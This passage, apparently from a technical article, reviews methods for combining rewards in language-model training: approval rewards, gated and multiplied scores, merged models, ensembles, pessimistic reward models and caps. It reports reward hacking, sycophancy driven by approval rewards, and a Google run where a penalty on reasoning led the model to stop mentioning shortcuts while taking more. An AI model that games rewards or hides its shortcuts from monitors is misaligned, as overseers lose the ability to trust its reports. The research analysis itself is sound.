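In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), another Meta team, tested the effect of adding an approval reward. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened for only about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on the new reward. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

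| Weight on approval | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount at both weights. These results seem to conflict with the introduction's claim that training maintained helpfulness and safety. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn, because people often give a heart to a message that ends a conversation.

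This is the closest published equivalent to OpenAI's April 2025 update. Both old objectives got worse after a reward for approval was added, even though the weights on the old rewards stayed the same. This was partly because the new reward conflicted with the old ones. The approval model penalised some justified refusals, and filtering its training data for safety hardly helped.

Han and colleagues used a variant of the mixture-of-judges method that gave each reward its own prompts but combined the approval reward linearly with the others. Keeping the prompts separate did not protect safety. OpenAI similarly found that goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

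The team's suggested remedy, which they did not test, is to count approval only when an answer has a high helpfulness score. This gate would probably stop the needless goodbyes. But the team found that approval and safety were negatively correlated, so approval would also need a safety gate, because a gate on helpfulness alone might still let approval weaken justified refusals.

### Rewards with a prerequisite

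Liu and colleagues, whose GDPO method standardises each reward separately, tested conditional rewards of this kind on mathematics problems. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones. Within about 100 steps, a small model received nearly the maximum reward for length, while its correctness dropped.

A lower weight on length did not reliably fix this. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 points on AIME, a set of competition problems. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore made the length reward depend on correctness:

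$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is short enough and correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer now earns nothing. The results for a seven-billion-parameter model on AIME show the effect:

| | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |
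| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |

With the plain reward, training for brevity had made the model somewhat less accurate. Under GDPO, adding the condition restored the lost accuracy but led to more overlong answers. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect once the condition was in place.

In a second experiment, on programming, Liu and colleagues trained one model with two rewards and another with three. The first reward was for passing tests, and the second was for a short answer, given only if the program passed every test. The third was for code that ran without an error, whether or not it passed the tests. The figures are for GDPO, with the two-reward result before the arrow and the three-reward result after it.

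| Test set | Tests passed | Answers over the limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% → 67.8% | 5.0% → 8.5% | 23.5% → 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% → 65.6% | 14.3% → 15.8% | 13.2% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% → 69.4% | 18.4% → 13.6% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% → 45.1% | 10.8% → 10.6% | 36.2% → 28.0% |

The third reward improved the behavior it targeted, but the model passed slightly fewer tests on all four sets. The effect on length was mixed, and with GRPO the share of overlong answers rose by 2.9 to 6 points on three sets. These losses are small, but the new reward was unlikely to conflict with the old ones, since a program has to run before it can pass a test. A reward for user approval could cause larger losses in the same position.

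*ReCode* (2025) uses a similar gate for programming. A reward model scores the quality of the written reasoning, and that score counts only if the program works. According to the paper, if the two rewards were simply added, the model could learn to raise its reasoning score without writing better code.

Gates of this kind check each answer separately, so very safe answers can't make up for unsafe ones, as they can under a limit on the average. But the gated reward doesn't reflect how badly an answer failed. If every answer to a prompt fails, they all get zero, and the gated reward gives GRPO no training signal for that prompt.

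### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

A product can distinguish a slight violation from a serious one. OpenAI used one in what it calls safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. For each safety-related prompt, the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1.

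OpenAI had previously trained its models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want, which made them sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The new reward depends on what the answer contains, so a model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

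The product gives a bare refusal almost no reward, like a dangerous answer, because the refusal is safe but its helpfulness $h$ is near zero. In the example of the partner's phone, a careful answer with a helpfulness of 0.1 would score 0.1, less than the harmful answer's 0.18. OpenAI's helpfulness model therefore gives high scores for indirect help too, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative. The product's ranking of refusals thus depends on how well that model identifies good ones.

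Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two otherwise similar versions of a model like o4-mini. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's first released reasoning model with the new training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Safe answers | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
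|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, the reviewers also rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe. In the comparison of GPT-5 Thinking with o3, they rated half as many clearly unsafe for GPT-5 Thinking. Automatic graders scored answers to about 9,000 prompts on a wider range of topics. The controlled model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and about as safe on openly malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

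On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the controlled model was as safe as its counterpart and more helpful. The released models differed more, with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posing a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the new reward can't be the only cause of this gap.

These results support safe-completion training as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the controlled models also learned from different example answers and Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that added the same scores. They describe the method as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but the product sets no minimum level of safety. For example, an answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ scores 0.63, which is higher than the 0.6 for a fully safe answer with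 $h = 0.6$.

The paper also does not explain how the product combines with OpenAI's other rewards. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a score for sycophancy as well, but has not said publicly whether the product includes that score or any reward for user approval. If an approval reward were outside the product, the harmful answer in the example could again receive the highest reward.

### Training separately and merging

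Developers can also keep objectives apart by training a separate copy of the model for each one. They can then choose a balance after training by deciding how much of each copy to use. Researchers often describe the available choices with the Pareto frontier. A model is on this frontier if every other available model that beats it on one objective does worse on another.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* provides an example. People ranked the answers of four models to the same questions, and the researchers turned the rankings into win rates:

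| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.384 | 0.586 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.318 | 0.550 |
| BFPO | 0.523 | 0.341 |
| Preference vectors | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Rewarded soups beat Safe RLHF on both measures, and preference vectors beat BFPO, a method based on DPO, on both as well, so neither Safe RLHF nor BFPO is on the frontier here. Rewarded soups and preference vectors are both on the frontier, because neither beats the other on both measures. Being on the frontier does not mean that either method is safe enough. A model that gave the best possible help with every harmful request would also be on the frontier, because no other model would be more helpful.

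Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, train one copy of a model with PPO for each reward and then average the copies' parameters. With a helpful copy and a harmless copy, the merged model is

$$\theta = w\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

The weights add up to one, so adding another copy leaves less weight for the existing ones. With equal weights, adding a third copy reduces the harmless copy's share from a half to a third.

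Preference vectors avoid this form of dilution. For each preference, the researchers train one copy with DPO on the usual comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the winners and losers swapped. Subtracting the second copy's parameters from the first's gives a direction, which they add to the starting model:

$$\phi_{\text{harmless}} = \theta_{\text{harmless}+} - \theta_{\text{harmless}-}$$

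$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{helpful}}\,\phi_{\text{helpful}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $\eta$ sets the strength of one preference, and changing it takes seconds. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, training took 4 hours, compared with 19 for Safe RLHF and 31 for rewarded soups. The merged model refused 10.1% of harmless factual questions, while Safe RLHF refused 21.2%.

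### Can a developer add a preference without retraining?

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* says that a new vector does not disrupt existing alignments. This is true of the old vectors themselves, which stay unchanged when the developer trains two more copies of the model for the new preference. But users talk to the merged model, whose behaviour depends on all the vectors together.

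The researchers tested this on a three-billion-parameter Llama model by adding a vector for psychological support, one for honesty, or both. Reward models scored the results, and higher is better:

| Vectors | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpful and harmless | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| With support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
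| With honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| With both | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Adding both vectors reduced the model's earlier gain in harmlessness by about 16% and its gain in helpfulness by a third. The support vector alone also lowered the honesty score below the starting model's. A new preference can therefore conflict with a corrected behaviour even if the old training is untouched, because its vector changes the same parameters.

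The developer could respond by raising $\eta_{\text{harmless}}$ and testing the model again. This is much quicker than another training run, but the developer is still resetting a weight by hand after noticing the damage. The researchers tried several strengths before using 1 for every vector, and they call choosing the strengths an open problem. Easy adjustment is also a risk, because a user who controls $\eta_{\text{harmless}}$ can make it negative and get a more harmful model.

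The method also worked less well with reinforcement learning. With vectors made using PPO instead of DPO, the eight-billion-parameter model refused about 70% of harmless questions. Repeated PPO runs produced quite different vectors for the same preference, while repeated DPO runs produced almost identical ones. A developer who relies on RLHF therefore could not count on a stored vector to represent the corrected behaviour as consistently as a DPO vector would.

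### Which methods have reached users?

Meta reported using its gate to train the released Llama 2 chat models, and OpenAI reported using safe-completions in GPT-5. During the live test of heart reactions, Meta AI users also talked to models trained with a variant of the mixture of judges. Xu and colleagues' own study was a research experiment, mostly on public data. GDPO is available in several training libraries, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on models with up to seven billion parameters. Academic researchers tested preference vectors and compared them with rewarded soups on models with up to eight billion parameters.

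## Do reward-model ensembles and reward caps protect a corrected behaviour?

All the methods so far depend on reward models or graders, and training can exploit their mistakes. Ensembles and caps are two remedies. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, so one model's mistake counts for less. A cap stops training from raising a reward beyond the point where it still tracks quality. Researchers developed both mainly to prevent overoptimisation, and neither necessarily protects an old behaviour from a new reward.

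### Measuring overoptimisation

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a great many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. The researchers produced 100,000 such comparisons and used 90% of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to score highly on a proxy and tracked both its proxy and gold scores.

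The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

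$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, $\alpha$ reflects the early gain, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 raises $d$ to 3 but lowers the gold score to 0.75.

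In these experiments, a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. It did not raise the gold score the model reached at a given distance from its starting point, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

Training for too long can undo a corrected behaviour that depends on an imperfect reward model, even if no new reward is added.

### Three ways to combine five scores

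An ensemble consists of several models of the same preference. They usually learn from the same comparisons but start from different random values, so they may make different mistakes on unusual answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(R_i)$$

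The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets its size. (This $\lambda$ is a fixed number, not a Lagrange multiplier.)

Suppose five reward models score a long, rambling answer. Four give it 2 points, but the fifth overrates long answers and gives it 7. The mean is 3, the minimum is 2 and the variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalised score is $3 - 2 = 1$. The table compares this answer with a sound one that all five models score similarly.

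| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Sound answer | 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.49 |

With the mean, one faulty model is enough to put the rambling answer first. The other two rules rank the sound answer first.

Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores makes sense only if the models share a scale. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the zero point, so one model might score every answer ten points higher than the others, and its score would never be the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

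Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from a single formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over the possible scores of one answer, and $\beta$ is the KL penalty coefficient. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. The first two terms of the formula's expansion give the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the penalised rule.

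For the rambling answer with $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives 2.22, while the two-term version gives the 1.0 in the table. The variance penalty can push an answer's score below the lowest score from any of the models, which the full formula never does.

### The 2023 ensemble study

Coste and colleagues used the same gold-and-proxy design as Gao and colleagues, but with open models. The gold model had seven billion parameters and the language model had 1.4 billion. Most experiments used ensembles of five proxies with 44 million parameters each. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so the researchers reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the experiment.

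With best-of-$n$, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. The minimum and the penalised rule showed no overoptimisation even with 12,500 candidate answers, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the penalised rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the language model then improved much less.

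Disagreement among the five models helps explain the result. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when PPO trained on the mean, but rose only about 20% with the penalised rule. Training on the mean had apparently led PPO to answers that some of the models overrated. Four or five models gave most of the benefit, and the gains added to those from larger reward models and more data.

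However, the labels were reversed at random, so the errors did not favour any particular kind of answer. Real annotators and users have consistent tastes, and a bias found throughout the data affects every member of an ensemble.

A smaller KL penalty may also have a drawback that this study did not measure. It lets the model move further from its starting point in every respect, including behaviours that the ensemble does not score. A developer who adopts an ensemble so that they can loosen the KL penalty therefore loses some of the weak protection that the penalty gave to earlier corrections.

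### When all the models make the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from different runs.

On ordinary test data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles with separate pretraining were also more effective than those with shared pretraining. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90%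 for one with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored these comparisons and may have overstated the gains. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen these data showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

Unlike in Coste and colleagues' results, averaging the ensemble's rewards usually did as well as any other rule, and taking the minimum did worse. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarising task, perhaps because scores vary more across small models.

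Some failures got past even the most diverse ensembles:

- The share of helpful-assistant answers in the form of a list rose to about 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and gave fewer numbers. A vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

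Every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves answers far from the training data, into regions where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models would then disagree little in those regions, so their disagreement would give little warning of the errors where it is most needed.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in mathematical form. Suppose each of $J$ models makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. If the models have no separate biases on the prompt, then

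$$\text{error variance of the mean} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

If five reward models have uncorrelated errors, the error variance of their mean is $0.2\sigma^2$ and their disagreement is $0.8\sigma^2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to $0.92\sigma^2$ and the disagreement falls to $0.08\sigma^2$. The models with correlated errors therefore agree far more, even though their mean is far less reliable.

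In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, an ensemble of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In the simple formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.8 independent models.

They also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose five models all rate flattering answers two points higher than honest ones. Either the flattering answers are that much better, or all five overrate them. The scores and the disagreement among the models are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish them.

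Outside evidence can also be unreliable. Afrin and Shihab used two additional reward models as independent checks, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are more like conversations where flattery matters.

One comparison tested rules for combining the scores of five reward models, using the combined score to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. No rule did reliably better than the plain mean, which picked a correct answer 10% of the time. The test was hard because only 3% of the answers, which a small language model wrote, were correct.

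### Merging reward models into one

Running five reward models for every answer takes a lot of compute. Averaging their parameters into a single model takes less. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* merged language models in a similar way, but this method merges only the reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes its own merged reward model, earlier work on parameter averaging made scores more reliable on answers unlike the training data.

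A merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise or minimum to take. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that weight averaging had so far combined only reward models with shared pretraining, the less diverse kind in their experiments. Weight averaging is therefore unlikely to remove a bias that all the original models have.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

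Another way to handle uncertainty is to give low scores to answers that the reward model has no good basis for judging. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this by training the reward model against its own favourite answers. A language model writes up to 128 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the best. Training then lowers the score of that answer relative to an ordinary answer from a reference model, while keeping the reward model consistent with the human comparisons:

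$$\min_r\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{best}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big] + \gamma\, L(r)$$

Here $L(r)$ is the usual loss on the comparisons and $\gamma$ is its weight. An answer's high score can fall without increasing this loss if it comes only from a gap in the data, but not if the comparisons support it.

The researchers tested this on Reddit summaries with models of one billion parameters. Another language model compared the results with summaries by people.

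| Win rate against human summaries | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while training on the pessimistic one worked well. But the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points better than ordinary training with a KL penalty. The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where pessimistic training scored 98.3% and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8%.

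Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead discourage the language model from choosing implausible tokens. Their reward model also learns from its training answers which tokens are plausible at each point, and during PPO any other token gets the lowest possible value. The researchers had found that the proxy predicted the gold model's preferences with 75.9% accuracy when every token in an answer was plausible, but only 58.1% otherwise.

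One experiment compared this method with ensembles of four reward models, using Alpaca-7B as the language model and proxy reward models of three sizes. Training with the ensembles still led to overoptimisation. With the new method, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score and ended higher than with any of the alternatives.

Other researchers measure uncertainty in different ways. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score in best-of-$n$, so unusual answers lose points. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose representations inside the reward model are far from those of the starting model's answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward when either the models or the human annotators disagree. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of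 reward hacking in simple grid worlds but does not test language models.

Keeping a model close to its reference during training on a fixed dataset may not make it safer when it later trains on its own new answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found, in experiments with reasoning models, that a more conservative first stage made later reward hacking worse. A developer who adds a reward to a finished model is starting this kind of later stage.

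### A new reward that every model is sure about

Ensembles and pessimistic reward models discount uncertain scores, so they don't help when a new reward conflicts with an old one and its scores are certain.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An existing reward for honesty gives an honest answer 2.0 points and a flattering one 0.5. The developer adds an ensemble of five models that predict user approval, and all five score the flattering answer higher.

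| | Honesty reward | Approval scores | Approval, mean minus penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.0 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 1.99 | 3.99 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 3.99 | 4.49 |

The flattering answer now wins by half a point. It would win by the same margin if the developer used only the middle approval model, because the five models' scores vary by the same small amount for both answers.

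If users prefer flattery, approval models that reward it are predicting the votes correctly, and more models or cleaner data would only make the predictions more accurate. The thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's GPT-4o update may have been a reward of this kind. The pessimistic training of Xu, Kang and colleagues would not help, because it keeps the reward model consistent with the votes. The method of Dai, Chen and colleagues would not help either, because flattering answers would be common enough in the voting data for it to treat them as familiar. Discounting rewards when annotators disagree could help if users were divided about flattery, but not if most of them liked it.

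Pessimism can even weaken an existing correction. Suppose the honesty reward also comes from five models, whose scores for the honest answer are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 because the plan is hard to judge. The mean is still 2, but the variance is also 2, so the penalised score is 1. If all five models score the flattering answer at 0.5, honesty's lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5, and the flattering answer's total is now 1.5 points higher.

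For a cost model, the rules have to work in the opposite direction. If five cost models score an answer −1, −1, −1, −1 and +4, the mean is 0. Subtracting the disagreement penalty of 2 would make the answer look safer because one model scored it as dangerous. The cautious choice is to add the penalty, or to use the highest cost instead of the lowest.

### Finding a cap for each reward

A cap limits a reward even when the reward model is confident. In their work on constrained training, Moskovitz and colleagues looked for what they call proxy points, the levels beyond which raising a reward makes answers worse.

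The researchers trained GPT-2 on conversations from the DailyDialog dataset and rewarded its replies with the wording score (METEOR) and the intent score. They measured true quality as the average of six other automatic scores. They chose scores they expected to fall if either reward was optimised too far, and did not intend them to represent human preferences.

First, they trained models on either the METEOR reward or the intent reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the quality score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to all the results to estimate quality from the two rewards. The reward values at the surface's highest point became the caps, which were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent in the main experiments.

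Moskovitz and colleagues tried four new training objectives based on these levels:

| Method | What training aims for | Requirement for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted distance from the caps | None beyond the fixed weights |
| μ-PPO | Staying close to the starting model | At least the cap |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | At most the cap |
| ξ-PPO | Staying close to the starting model | Exactly the cap |

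μ-PPO and ξ-PPO minimise the KL divergence as their main objective instead of using it as a side penalty, and the rewards only have to reach their levels. In ξ-PPO, a reward's multiplier can also become negative, so training pushes the reward back down if it rises past its cap.

Only ξ-PPO and μ-PPO beat the weighted sum, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO. Both also beat PPO-SAT. In one run of All-PPO, the multipliers and rewards swung widely throughout training.

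Caps also help explain why ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO at three times the standard 128,000 steps. With a weighted sum, the policy has an incentive to keep increasing each reward throughout training, but a cap removes that incentive once the reward reaches the capped level.

The caps had to be fairly accurate. With caps 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With caps 10% too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful and neglected the KL divergence, which also lowered quality. For the intent reward, these caps were about 0.43 and 0.53, instead of 0.48.

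### What happens to the caps when a reward arrives

The best pair of caps, found by searching for both together, differed from the pair the researchers found by looking at each reward alone, and training with it gave better results. The rewards were correlated, so raising one also moved the other. A third reward could shift both existing caps, so a developer would have to search for all three together instead of keeping the old two and finding only the new one.

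Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the training this search requires by adjusting the caps during a single run. Their method trains the model to one set of caps, measures quality, and uses the result to choose the next set. The run was twice as long as a standard one but replaced about ten preliminary runs. The method sometimes settled on a pair of caps that was better than similar pairs but not the best overall, and the researchers had not tried it with more than two rewards.

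Either search needs a measure of true quality that includes the behaviour at risk. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy before the April 2025 update, so a search based on its existing tests could have set the cap on user approval too high.

Even an accurate cap on a new reward only limits the damage to an old behaviour. In the earlier bell-curve example, adding a conflicting approval reward with a fixed weight raised average approval from −0.60 to 0.40 and average cost from −1.0 to −0.6. If the developer caps average approval at 0, the approval reward's effective weight falls from 1 to 0.6, and average cost is −0.76. Keeping the cost at −1.0 would require a cap of −0.60, the original approval level, so the new reward would have no effect. A requirement on the old behaviour, such as Safe RLHF's limit on cost, protects it more directly than a cap on each new reward.

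Capped training showed a further weakness when Dai, Chen and colleagues included it in their comparison with ensembles. The constraint held the proxy reward close to its cap, as intended, but the gold score kept changing. Individual answers can change while the average reward stays near its cap, just as they can under a limit on average cost.

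## Which failures can a constraint not prevent?

A constraint limits a score during a training run. It has no effect on behaviour the score doesn't measure, and it no longer applies when the run ends. A model can also learn to lower its score without changing the behaviour the score is meant to measure.

### Behaviours that nobody measures

To limit sycophancy with a constraint in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI would have needed a sycophancy scorer whose average matched the real rate, prompts that tempt a model to flatter, and a threshold, such as the previous version's score. It would have had to use all three in the same training run as the thumbs-up reward. But the company had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, so it had no score to limit. A scorer that measured only praise would still have missed some of the update's other faults, such as urging impulsive actions.

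Developers who deliberately correct a behaviour usually have a score for it, because they need one to see whether the correction worked. That score can later become a constraint. But a behaviour that stays in check as a side effect of other training may have no such score. OpenAI believes sycophancy was kept in check this way before the update.

More scorers would reduce the problem but not remove it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that every scorer simplifies a complicated aim, so it gives some very different answers the same score. A flawed scorer might rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally, and training would then favour whichever is easier to produce. The survey presents this as a hypothesis about rewards, but it applies equally to constraints, which depend on the same kinds of scorer.

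### The upkeep of a long list

A developer can add a constraint after each failure, but every constraint needs a scorer, prompts and a threshold, and someone has to keep them up to date. Dai and colleagues spent about $70,000 on annotation for Safe RLHF, which had only one constraint. Language models can now do much of the labelling. Han used a language model to correct his scorers' averages, with about 200 labels per scorer. At that rate, 20 constraints would need about 4,000 labels. Those labels could go out of date if a new reward changed the kinds of answers the model writes.

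A long list of constraints also leaves less data for each one. If a batch of 512 answers has to cover 20 constraints with separate prompts, each constraint gets about 26 answers. If the true violation rate is 5%, those 26 answers typically include one or two violations, and the measured rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The multiplier would then respond mostly to sampling noise. Reducing the error to 1 point would mean averaging over about 19 batches, which would delay the response to a real increase in violations.

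Constraints can use the same prompts if the behaviours they limit can occur in the same answers. A judge then has to check each answer for all of those behaviours.

### Hiding a behaviour instead of stopping it

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give an example from Google of a model that changed what it wrote more than what it did. In one training run, the company had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task properly. The run was small and not part of any production model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

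| | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model talked about shortcuts much less, so a developer who counted the suspicious terms would have seen a large improvement, but it seems to have taken more shortcuts. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80.

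In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which ordinary training for a high reward could have produced.

Google's run used a penalty, not a constraint, so it had no set limit on hacking and no multiplier to enforce one. But a constraint on the same measure would have the same problem. Suppose a developer requires that the model mention a shortcut in no more than 5% of its answers, and that an honest attempt earns 0.6 points on average while a shortcut earns 1.

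| | Reward | Measured cost | Value when $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes an honest attempt score higher than a shortcut the model discusses openly, but a shortcut it doesn't mention scores highest at every positive value of $\lambda$. As the model learns not to mention its shortcuts, the measured rate falls below 5% and the multiplier drops to zero. The developer then sees the model meeting the constraint easily.

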